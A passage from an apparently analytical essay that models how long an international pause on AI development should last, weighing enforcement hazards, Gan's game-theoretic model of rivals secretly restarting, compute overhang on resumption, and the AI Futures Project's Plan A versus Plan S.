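| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18.0 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 24.7 years |

Doubling the death rate more than halves the best pause when the launch risk is 20%, but makes no difference when it is 50%. At a 50% risk, the rapid progress of the first 1.3 years is worth waiting for at either death rate, but the slow progress afterwards is not. Lower mortality lengthens the best pause most when the launch risk is high, and would lengthen it further if people discounted the future less. At a 1.5% discount rate, the best pause after the fall in mortality is 14.9 years for a 50% risk and 33.8 years for an 80% risk.

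The pessimistic test describes a more dangerous world in general. Bostrom's examples are new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones, political breakdown and a major war, all brought on by AI systems just short of AGI. Those dangers could arise even if nobody enforced a pause. He doesn't estimate how much danger enforcement would add, and he doesn't base the doubling on any enforcement scheme.

An enforcement hazard would still enter Bostrom's equations as extra mortality that lasts until the launch. Read that way, his test of an additional 2.5% a year is extreme, because it means about 200 million expected deaths for every year of the pause, more than three times the number of people who now die each year from all causes.

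### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom discusses enforcement only after presenting his models, in a list of ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He gives these harms no probabilities and leaves them out of his equations. Many of them fit one of the three forms, and which one depends on when the harm would occur.

| Form | Items from Bostrom's list |
|---|---|
| One-time shock (q) | The push for a pause convinces governments that AI is a strategic prize and intensifies their rivalry. Campaigning turns some people to extremism or violence. |
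| Added yearly hazard (ε) | Countries accuse each other of cheating, and conflict follows. The apparatus that enforces the pause moves society towards totalitarianism. A recession makes people treat the world as a fight over limited resources. |
| Raised resumption risk (k) | Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. Development moves to secret programmes, less scrupulous developers or the military, where safety work may be worse. |

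The boundaries are not sharp. For example, rivalry that starts with the campaign for a pause could persist for years and would then belong partly in ε. Some threats could also be counted twice, because Bostrom includes the longer exposure to threats that advanced AI could have reduced, but λ already covers those that exist without a slowdown.

A pause could become a permanent ban without any violence. In the survival model, a launch that never comes is worth almost as little as a catastrophe, so a 0.5% yearly chance that the pause becomes permanent has the same effect on the best length as a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction. Bostrom suggests this could happen if, each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge find the immediate risk too frightening and postpone the launch again. Competition would normally prevent this, but a single international authority with control over timing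 might postpone the launch indefinitely.

Other items would lower r instead of adding a hazard. Badly designed rules could burden researchers with paperwork that doesn't reduce danger, and AI companies might respond to calls for a pause by sidelining their safety staff. A pause that came too early could also make people less willing to accept a later one that would do more good.

Which of these dangers matter depends on who stops. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take precautions. This needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but present leads would allow only a few months. A moratorium by one government could last longer, but with a greater risk of militarisation and of a seizure of power from within. An effective worldwide ban with no military exemption might avoid those two problems, but would raise the risk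 of permanent prohibition and global tyranny. Looser enforcement would reduce that risk but leave more room for secret projects, so trying to lower ε could raise k.

### The same hazard from two moral standpoints

The effect of enforcement hazard on the best wait depends on which other harms of waiting the analyst counts. Suppose p0 is 50% and r is 10%. One analyst uses Bostrom's basic model and counts the years of life of people now alive. Another uses the survival model and counts only whether humanity survives. Both add the same ε to each year's danger before launch.

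| Added yearly hazard (ε) | Best wait, counting present lives | Launch risk accepted | Best wait, counting long-run survival | Launch risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 years | 19% | 39 years | 1% |
| 0.5% | 8.0 years | 23% | 22 years | 6% |
| 1% | 6.8 years | 25% | 16 years | 10% |
| 2.5% | 4.2 years | 33% | 8.9 years | 21% |

An added yearly hazard of 0.5% shortens the first analyst's wait by a year and a half and the second's by 17 years. It raises the first analyst's yearly danger by a fifth, from 2.5% to 3%, and the second's sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%. Ordinary mortality in Bostrom's model is much larger than the danger of enforcement. As the added hazard, ε, grows, the two waits become closer in length, because enforcement becomes a major part of the danger for both analysts.

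Warnings about war or tyranny should therefore matter most to people who want a long pause for the sake of future generations, because people who count only present lives already favour a short pause for reasons that have little to do with enforcement.

The two analysts may disagree about the size of ε. Because the first analyst's model measures mainly how long people live, the first would give more weight to a war from which humanity could recover, while the second might give more to a bloodless slide into lasting tyranny.

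Binder found a similar gap between selfish actors and humanity as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Bostrom counts everyone alive, which is broader than a selfish standpoint, but high launch risks are still acceptable from his standpoint because each person can wait only a few decades.

### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models do not support any particular policy by themselves and that he would not defend the person-affecting standpoint as correct. He regards it as one part of a more plausible moral view and thinks it useful to work out its implications. He had also meant to analyse the interests of future generations, but left that for later.

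The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the comments on Bostrom's post that the model leaves out much of what living people want, including that their children have happy lives, that they live in a world they understand, and that the world does not end. Kulveit also argued that, in the comparison with risky surgery, a planner who maximises years of healthy life takes the decision away from the patient. Bostrom replied that the analysis could inform a choice without settling who should make it. He added that people who worry about their children may want a later launch, but people with ageing parents may want an earlier one. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end needs an analysis of existential risk, which the paper does not attempt.

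Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought the moral assumption largely determined the answer. If only the living matter, and only AI can give them very long lives, it is unsurprising that they should gamble on AI. Habryka added that earlier generations, following the same reasoning, would have risked everything on slim chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct.

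Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they were serving their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on current services than on the distant future, and they leave later generations with large debts. Another commenter cited a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about their own, but objected that the model goes much further by assuming they are indifferent to extinction so long as everyone now alive has a happy life.

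Habryka is right about that gap, and even a modest concern for the future changes the result a good deal. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, purely self-interested people would wait eight months and expect 1,120 years of life. Giving up 10% of those years, which leaves 1,008, allows a wait of 11 years and lowers the launch risk from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the wait is at least 28 years in every case the reader examined.

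Even within this standpoint, some commenters disputed what would be best for the living. Several asked why the paper gives no probability that medicine will extend lives without superintelligence, when Bostrom says that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best launch date back considerably. They also mentioned cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but noted that very few people sign up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow.

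Others questioned whether death is the worst outcome for the living, since a few people who controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Even without servitude, the benefits might go mostly to the rich. If only one person in a hundred received the 1,400-year life and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would rise to just under 54 years. The highest risk worth taking in an immediate launch would then fall from 97% to about 25%.

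## A hazard that grows with time: Gan's model of a pause between two rivals

With a constant ε, enforcing a pause is as dangerous in its fifteenth year as in its first. That may be too optimistic for a pause between rival powers. If both keep adding computing power while their AI systems stop improving, a country that cheats in the third year can pull ahead faster than one that cheats in the first, and its rival has less time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how fast this response time shrinks and when it becomes too short for the agreement to hold.

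### Why a secret restart gets faster

In Gan's example, a follower is six months behind a leader. Both stop trying to make their AI more capable at about the point where the leader's systems can automate machine-learning engineering, but they continue their safety research. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader's capabilities if it secretly resumed development while the leader remained paused.

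The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader already knows. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. If a is constant and the gap at the start is G, catch-up takes

(1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a) months.

Diffusion fades as the gap narrows, so the follower has to close the last part of it through its own slower research. A follower six months behind can therefore need 12 months to catch up. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and to fit them Gan has to assume that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

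G stays the same during the pause, but a changes. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme started a year later would do its own research twice as fast. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two, even though the leader's visible lead has not shrunk.

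### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

The response window is the time a country has to respond to a rival's secret advance by abandoning the pause and racing. Gan sets it equal to catch-up time minus the time needed to restart development, which is zero in the main example.

Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. These numbers combine the value of survival, the value of strategic control and the cost of development. A country that keeps the agreement is certain of 2.5, while one that cheats gets 3.2 if it goes undiscovered and 1.0 if it is caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery within the window reaches 32%.

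If monitoring would expose an active cheat at a rate of m findings a month, the chance of discovery is 1 − e^(−m × window). Deterrence therefore requires

m × window ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

The m required is inversely proportional to the length of the window. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so m can't exceed 0.056. The required m reaches that cap when the window shrinks to 6.89 months.

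| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff from cooperation after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than pay for the inspections. Before then, Gan calls cooperation "supportable", meaning only that it is a stable outcome, as mutual racing always is.

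Deterrence in this sense only makes cheating unprofitable on average, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would require monitoring six times as intensive, which is more than three times the level either country would pay for.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
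| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

The figure for cheaper monitoring marks the point where the game stops applying. From month 31.8, a cheat could no longer catch up before Gan's pause is due to end at month 36. Gan estimates that matched safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe during and after a completed pause by about a third. This raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and leaves less to gain from cheating.

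In Gan's model, the shared danger of AI also favours the agreement, because the assumed chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result by assuming that a country gains no safety by holding back. A catastrophe then harms the country that launches and the country that waits equally, so the harm, however large, does not affect the decision to launch first. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that a moratorium can serve both states' self-interest if they think losing control of superintelligence would be harmful enough. But the states in their model choose only once, so it cannot show a moratorium becoming harder to sustain over time, a limitation they acknowledge.

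### How much weight the dates can bear

The month-18.9 result depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, which are milder than the risks in Gan's own scenario. In that scenario, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a completed 36-month pause only 2.3% of the time. With those figures, a leader that discovered cheating early on would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4. If full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 25% risk instead of the scenario's 75%, cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only through month 0.1.

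The model also treats the leader as having lost once the follower passes the level at which the leader paused. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military use.

Computing power may grow more slowly than Gan assumes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months, not every six as in Gan's model. A rough recalculation with that rate moves the last supportable date to about month 26. A treaty that stopped the production of AI chips, as MIRI's draft would at first, could slow the growth of the hazard much further, but the hazard could still grow if secret research made better use of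 existing chips.

The cost of monitoring matters most and is the hardest input to estimate. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far to the companies that own them, and probably much of the remainder, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. Hiding a site with the power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but inspectors could not rule it out. A secret programme might not need to be that large, because in Gan's example the leader could match the speed of the follower's own research with 1.7% of its computing power.

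Whether 19 months is long enough to be useful depends on r. In Gan's scenario, safety research works very fast. A 24-month pause that both sides honour lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can then prevent a disaster in the other. If it can't, the chance with the pause is 79%. In the reference calculation, where r is 10% a year, waiting 18.9 months would lower launch risk only from 20% to 17%.

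### From a shorter window to a higher hazard

Gan gives no probability of war. A country that discovers cheating responds only by restarting its own AI programme. Every finding in the game is true and visible to both countries, so neither can retaliate by mistake. Gan leaves false findings and private monitoring to a richer model. The claim that ε rises as the window shrinks is therefore an inference, not a result of the paper.

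The inference assumes that short deadlines make governments act more hastily. A government with a year to respond can check a suspicious report, demand an inspection and negotiate, but one with three months may have to act on the first report. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that fear of a rival's sudden advantage could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis, even if the fear were unfounded. They are writing about an open race, but a pause in which either side could break out within months would produce the same fear. Other analysts they cite doubt that the advantage would be decisive, because countermeasures could protect nuclear forces and espionage could soon erase a lead.

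More intensive monitoring might add to the danger. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed for deterrence doubles in about two years. If false alarms rose in proportion, and each carried the same chance of starting a war, ε would double as well. This matters mainly for a pause that continues under pressure, because two countries that are free to leave may abandon the agreement before the hazard has risen far.

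One way to stop the hazard rising is to hold the response window constant instead of the level of AI. *AI breakout time*, a proposal posted on LessWrong in September 2026, is modeled on the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The proposal would keep every developer two to three years away from dangerous AI, and tighten the limits on chips and models whenever better algorithms shortened that time. But its author thinks AI is already within one or two years of improving itself without human help. Restoring the margin would mean destroying some of the best existing models, which would lower ε but probably raise q by making the pause more dangerous to impose.

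### What a rising hazard does to the best length

Suppose ε starts at zero and rises by g each year, so that after t years it is gt. Adding up the hazard over a pause of T years gives gT²/2, and the value of the pause becomes

V(T) = e^(−λT − gT²/2) (1 − p0 e^(−rT)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the same condition as before, with the hazard at date T on the right:

r p(T) / (1 − p(T)) = λ + gT.

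T has no simple formula, but it is easy to find numerically. If g is 0.1 percentage points a year, the best length in the reference calculation falls from 30 years to about 8.4. Launch risk is then 8.6%, and the chance of a good outcome is 87.5%.

The decision to end the pause depends on the current hazard, not the average. Over those 8.4 years ε averages 0.42%, and a constant hazard of 0.42% would allow a pause of 14 years. But by the end ε has reached 0.84%, and each further year does more harm than good. Governments that judged the danger by the pause's record so far would continue it too long.

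A constant hazard of 0.5% a year does equally well at its best length, which makes the two cases easy to compare.

| | ε constant at 0.5% | ε rising from zero by 0.1 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Best length | 12.6 years | 8.4 years |
| Chance of a good outcome at that length | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Chance if the pause lasts ten years longer than that | 85.5% | 80.3% |
| Longest pause that does better than none | 36 years | 18.6 years |
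| Best length if p0 is 50% | 22 years | 13.6 years |

A rising hazard limits the pause more firmly because the total hazard grows with the square of the pause's length, so doubling the pause quadruples the enforcement hazard. Pausing ten years too long lowers the chance of a good outcome by two percentage points under the constant hazard and by seven under the rising one. After 30 years, the best length when enforcement is safe, that chance is down to 61%. A more dangerous AI also justifies less extra waiting than it does under the constant hazard, as the last row shows. The best length falls most when safety research is slow, dropping from 72 years to 3.6 if r is 2% a year.

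Better enforcement lengthens the best pause by less when the hazard grows over time. Cutting a constant ε from 1% to 0.1% lengthens the best pause from 7 years to 23. If ε doubles every two years, as the false-alarm argument suggests, cutting its starting value from 0.1% to 0.01% lengthens the best pause only from 6.7 years to 11.6. To justify a much longer pause, governments would have to slow the hazard's growth, for example by limiting the supply of chips.

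In the reference case, an enforcement hazard that starts at zero and rises over time never rules out a pause entirely, because the hazard is close to zero in the first months, when waiting is most valuable.

### If enforcement becomes safer

The hazard could also fall as inspectors learn where the chips are and what normal activity looks like, and as officials settle disputes without a war. Monitoring may become cheaper, which in Gan's model can offset the shrinking window. Gan adds that expecting to renew an agreement many times could make cooperation easier. No country has yet taken part in an AI pause, so there is no record from which to judge whether growing trust would outweigh growing computing power.

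If ε starts at 1% a year and halves every five years, the best length is 28 years, with an 89.5% chance of a good outcome, compared with 7 years and 83.4% when ε stays at 1%. The falling hazard adds up to no more than 7% however long the pause lasts, so after the early years there is little reason to end the pause.

A hazard that falls quickly acts much like a one-time shock. Suppose it starts at 4% a year and halves every two years. If the hazard were constant, 2.4% a year would be enough to rule out any pause. For the first 2.3 years, each extra month of waiting does more harm than good, and the chance of a good outcome drops from 80% to 78.8%. A six-year pause breaks even, and a 30-year pause is best, raising the chance to 85.6%. A government that reviewed the pause after one year and looked only one year ahead would end it, because the chance of a good outcome would still be falling.

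## Higher AI risk on resumption: compute that accumulates during a pause

The enforcement hazards considered so far end when the pause does. The factor k, which represents raised resumption risk, applies only afterwards and makes the launch more dangerous.

### Why a restart could be more dangerous

The best-known reason AI risk could be higher after a pause is compute overhang. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, describes a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities that governments then lift completely. Chips keep improving during the ban. As soon as it ends, developers can train systems with far more computing power than anyone has used before, and AI might make five years' worth of progress in a much shorter time.

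Safety researchers would then have less time to work with each generation of systems, and society would have less time to adapt. Nobody would have experience with the moderately capable systems that would otherwise have appeared during the five years, whose failures might have been mild enough to learn from.

Better algorithms can also accumulate during a pause. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, although very low limits might slow it somewhat.

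The secret and military programmes on Bostrom's list would raise launch risk even without a sudden jump in capabilities, because the first project to launch might ignore the safety methods everyone else had developed during the pause.

### Whether other technologies have caught up after a pause

AI Impacts looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good ones. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, jet engines improved because air forces wanted them. Once drivers could put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it did not quite return to its pre-war trend, and then progress paused again.

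AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and the guidelines that followed left the field more restricted than it had been before the halt. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field that governments have shut down, and chipmakers have less reason to improve their products if a major customer stops growing. AI Impacts therefore thinks AI would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one, though it accepts that an overhang is plausible.

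Some of these reasons may not apply to AI. If companies could keep selling access to existing models during a pause, they would still want more and better chips. Losing skilled staff would matter less if AI systems were doing most of the research. In *Cruxes for Overhang*, Stein-Perlman (2023) asks whether a laboratory that stops scaling up its training runs would later catch up to where it would have been, or merely resume scaling at the old rate. Stein-Perlman expects something in between.

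### Why catching up lowers the risk in Gan's model

Fast catch-up need not be dangerous. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* contains a case in which it makes a pause safer. The model covers the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and the first that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. In slightly different notation from Gan's, the monthly hazard is

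[h(F) + j(F) v] e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best AI system, which rises from 0 to 1 over the period, and v is the speed of that rise. The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger of operating a system of that capability. The step hazard, j(F), is the danger of each unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by v gives a monthly rate. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves both hazards.

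Suppose safety research achieves nothing, so S stays at zero. Doubling the speed of development then leaves the total step hazard unchanged, because that hazard is twice as high each month but lasts half as many months. The total state hazard falls, because the company spends less time operating each dangerous system.

Gan uses this case to calculate the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, assuming it brings no safety benefit. The first system has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. During the pause, computing power quadruples, which doubles the speed of research. When development resumes, the company moves through the early stages about twice as fast as it would have without the pause and through the last stages about a third faster, so it finishes in 11.2 months instead of 18. The shorter exposure to the later, more dangerous systems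 lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.201.

On balance, the cumulative hazard falls by 0.173. The AI Futures Project judges the probability of catastrophe to be 75% under full-speed development, and this reduction lowers it to about 70%. Excluding the danger of the pause itself, the risk after resumption is about 69%, which corresponds to a k of 0.93.

The result depends on when the pause starts, because a company that stops later has to operate a more dangerous system while it waits. A 12-month pause raises the overall risk if it begins after month 12.8, and one that begins in month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the pause can start as late as month 30 and still help, but pausing at the beginning lowers the risk by only 2.3 points.

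Slowing development throughout has the opposite effect from an early pause. If safety research achieves nothing, a constant limit on research computing that extends development from 18 months to 30 raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every level of capability.

The benefit of catching up also requires later systems to be much more dangerous to operate than earlier ones. If they were all equally dangerous, the pause would add 5.2 months of exposure, because it delays the end of the period by that much. Gan also stops counting hazard once the final system is complete, assuming that an AI still under control could help make its successors safe. If that system remained dangerous, reaching it quickly would offer much less protection.

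When safety research does work, a fast restart increases the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's main scenario, a company that spends a 12-month pause on safety research and then develops AI at its original pace faces a 15% risk. If it uses its accumulated computing power to catch up, the risk is 20%, even with the pause starting at its best date. Both are far below 75%, but the faster restart leaves less time for safety research between systems. The company could instead return to its original pace, which would take only an eighth of its chips, rather than half, after a year of growth in computing power.

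### When faster development adds danger

In Gan's model, the step hazard is proportional to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for other relationships by making the hazard proportional to v^ζ, where the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly danger responds to speed. Since faster development spends less time on each advance, the total danger of a given advance is proportional to

v^(ζ−1).

If ζ is 1, speed has no effect on the total danger. If ζ is below 1, faster development is safer. If ζ is above 1, it is riskier, because the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. With a ζ of 2, for example, doubling the speed makes each month four times as dangerous but halves the number of months, so the total danger doubles.

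A ζ above 1 means that risky experiments are more dangerous when people run them at the same time than when they run them one after another. This could be true of AI if developers need time to notice a problem in one system before building the next. Gan identifies this as the worry behind compute overhang and acknowledges that the early-pause result depends on the step hazard being proportional to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave the value of ζ open.

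A ζ slightly above 1 would not reverse Gan's result, because the company would still save time operating dangerous systems. In a recalculation of the 12-month pause with the same hazards at full speed, the result reverses at a ζ of about 1.64, where doubling the speed roughly triples the monthly step hazard. At a ζ of 2, the pause raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%.

A good policy response could offset some of the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a society that chooses how much consumption to give up for safety and tightens its precautions when development becomes more dangerous. They find that once the society is already making such sacrifices, a brief acceleration can lower total risk even when ζ is above 1. This works better for precautions that protect against many dangers at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, than for safety equipment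 that every laboratory needs separately. The result also assumes that governments choose the best policy, which seems least likely if a pause has just collapsed and rivals are rushing to restart.

### Four forms of raised resumption risk

In the reference calculation, whether a riskier restart justifies a longer or shorter pause depends on how the extra risk changes with time. Let P(T) be the launch risk after a pause of T years, including any increase caused by the pause. The chance of a good outcome is

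V(T) = e^(−λT) (1 − P(T)),

and another year of waiting helps as long as

−P′(T) / (1 − P(T)) > λ.

The term −P′(T) is the rate at which launch risk is falling. A pause that has made launch risk much higher than it would otherwise have been can therefore still be worth continuing if that risk is falling quickly.

**A fixed factor.** Suppose any pause, however short, multiplies launch risk by k. Then P(T) = k p0 e^(−rT), and the best length is

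T* = (1/r) ln[ k p0 (r + λ) / λ ],

which is longer than before by ln(k)/r. With a k of 1.5, the best pause lengthens from 30 years to 34. The restart is 50% riskier on any given date, so governments should wait about four more years for safety research to cancel the increase.

Short pauses, however, lower the chance of a good outcome. A two-year pause lowers it from 80% to 75%, and a pause has to last about 4.2 years to break even. Compared with a pause that leaves launch risk unchanged, the factor lowers the chance of a good outcome by 3.6 percentage points for a ten-year pause, but by only half a point for a 30-year pause. If safety research is slow, with r at 2% a year, the break-even length is about 26 years.

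Even a very large k does not rule out a long pause. With a k of 5, catastrophe would be certain if the launch came immediately after the pause began, but a 46-year pause would still give a 94.5% chance of a good outcome. This assumes that safety research reduces the extra danger as effectively as it reduces the original launch risk.

**A fixed addition.** Safety research may not help if a secret project launches first and ignores it. Suppose a pause creates a one-in-ten chance of this, and that such a launch has a 50% risk of catastrophe. This adds about five percentage points once the ordinary launch risk is low. If the addition, c, is exactly five points for every length of pause, launch risk is p0 e^(−rT) + c and the best length is

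T* = (1/r) ln[ p0 (r + λ) / (λ(1 − c)) ].

The best pause then lasts 30.6 years, only about six months longer than without the addition, because safety research removes as much risk each year as before. The chance of a good outcome falls to 91.2%, and a pause has to last about three years to break even. These results are very close to those for a one-time shock of 5%, although here the danger comes at the end of the pause instead of the beginning.

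**A growing addition.** The chance that a secret project launches first might increase as the pause continues. If the addition grows by g each year, launch risk becomes p0 e^(−rT) + gT, and the best length satisfies

r p0 e^(−rT) = g + λ(1 − P(T)).

Each year's gain from safety research now has to exceed the background hazard and the new danger from secret projects combined. If secret projects add half a percentage point of launch risk for each year of pause, the best pause is about 12 years, with a 12% launch risk and an 86.9% chance of a good outcome. An added yearly hazard of 0.5% has almost the same effect. If secret projects add more than about 1.9 points a year, launching today is better than any pause.

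**A growing factor.** The factor might also grow with the length of the pause, for example as computing power accumulates. Suppose it grows exponentially at a rate of a per year, so k = e^(aT). Launch risk is then

P(T) = p0 e^(−(r−a)T).

The growing factor lowers the rate of safety progress from r to a net r − a, which replaces r in the original formula for the best pause length.

| Yearly growth of the factor (a) | Net rate of safety progress | Best length | Launch risk at that date | Chance of a good outcome |
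|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30 years | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 46 years | 2.0% | 93.6% |
| 8% | 2% | 72 years | 4.8% | 88.6% |
| 9% | 1% | 79 years | 9.1% | 84.0% |
| 9.5% | 0.5% | 36 years | 16.7% | 80.4% |
| 9.6% or more | 0.4% or less | none | 20.0% | 80.0% |

A growth rate of 5% multiplies the launch risk after a 46-year pause by about ten, from 0.2% to 2%, which is still far below today's 20%. As the growth rate increases, the best length rises to about 80 years and then drops to zero, as it does with slow safety research in the baseline model. The drop happens over a very small range of growth rates, but the choice matters little by then. At a growth rate of 9.5%, even the best pause improves on launching today by less than half a percentage point.

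An analyst who knows only that AI will be riskier after a pause therefore can't tell whether the pause should be longer or shorter. The best length could be 12 or 46 years, depending on how the extra risk grows and whether safety research can reduce it.

### How quickly the factor could grow

The exponent ζ gives a rough way to connect accumulated computing power with k. Suppose all the danger comes from making AI more capable, and that resumed development runs m times as fast as it would have without the pause. Then

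k = m^(ζ−1).

If development is twice as fast, a ζ of about 1.6 gives the factor of 1.5 used above. If m itself grows exponentially during the pause at a rate of u per year, the factor grows at

a = u(ζ − 1).

In Gan's scenario, computing power grows fast enough to double research speed every year, so u is about 69%. With r at 10% a year, a ζ of only 1.14 would be enough to rule out a pause. If computing power doubled every nine months, the rate Epoch AI reported for AI chip sales in October 2026, the threshold would be about 1.21. Both thresholds are well below the 1.64 needed to reverse Gan's result, partly because this calculation leaves out the benefit of spending less time with dangerous systems.

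These thresholds assume that computing power keeps growing at the same rate throughout the pause. This may be reasonable for a few years but is impossible over several decades. If growth slows, the factor may level off, and a longer pause can become worthwhile again.

For example, suppose k grows by 20% a year for five years, compounded continuously, and then stays at about 2.7 because chip factories have stopped adding to the stock. Launch risk rises from 20% to 33% over those five years, then takes about five more years to fall back to 20%. A five-year pause would lower the chance of a good outcome to 67%, but a 40-year pause would raise it to 95%.

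In this example, launch risk rises as long as the factories keep running, so governments that ended the pause after five years because AI had become more dangerous would restart when that risk was highest. Stopping chip production at the start of the pause, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would keep k smaller and allow a shorter pause to break even.

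## When the agreement breaks down: Plan A, Plan S and the objection to stockpiled compute

Governments that can choose when to end a pause can wait until safety research has cancelled any extra danger the pause created. If the agreement collapses, they lose that choice, and development restarts whatever the launch risk is at that point. The AI Futures Project recommends advancing slowly under an international deal (Plan A) rather than stopping completely (Plan S), mainly because it fears such a collapse.

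### Slow progress or none

Plan A is a recommendation written as a story. In 2029 the US and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence, and other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain join later. Each country declares its computing power, and for about a year nobody trains new models. Training then resumes under joint rules. About five years into the deal, AI matches top human experts at almost every task. Progress then nearly stops for another five years, until researchers are very confident they can align something more capable.

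During the deal, AI improves mainly because companies use more computing power. The rules hold back better algorithms, which a secret project could copy more easily than it could hide a large data centre. Companies must publish their algorithms and training code, though not the trained models, so that other countries can object to dangerous methods. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the plan. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and verification might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one.

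Under Plan S, nobody makes AI more capable. In the version *AI 2040* describes, all major nations ban AI research, computer scientists come to regard it much as biologists regard human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold. *AI 2040* is more sympathetic to a version in which AI development halts for three to five years and then resumes much more slowly than under Plan A.

Plan S has a simpler rule than Plan A because it only requires everyone to stop training new systems. Plan A requires officials to keep judging which systems are safe, and one of its authors concedes that a catastrophic misjudgment is more likely than under Plan S. Commenters who prefer Plan S doubt that governments could make these judgments well for ten years across dozens of companies.

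### Why a full stop might not last

The paper argues that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so, because treaties do not last forever. Its example is the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about thirty years. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

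One of them guesses that Plan S would be less stable than Plan A, because better AI could supply technologies that hold the deal together, though AI progress might also be destabilising. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review posted on LessWrong, adds an economic reason. Growth would be much slower under Plan S, whereas under Plan A the US could soften job losses with a "Citizen's Dividend" of $45,000 in 2032. The review also predicts that slowing research tenfold would take intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance, because legitimate and forbidden work are much harder to tell apart than they are in cloning. Plan S could therefore carry a higher yearly enforcement hazard even while it held.

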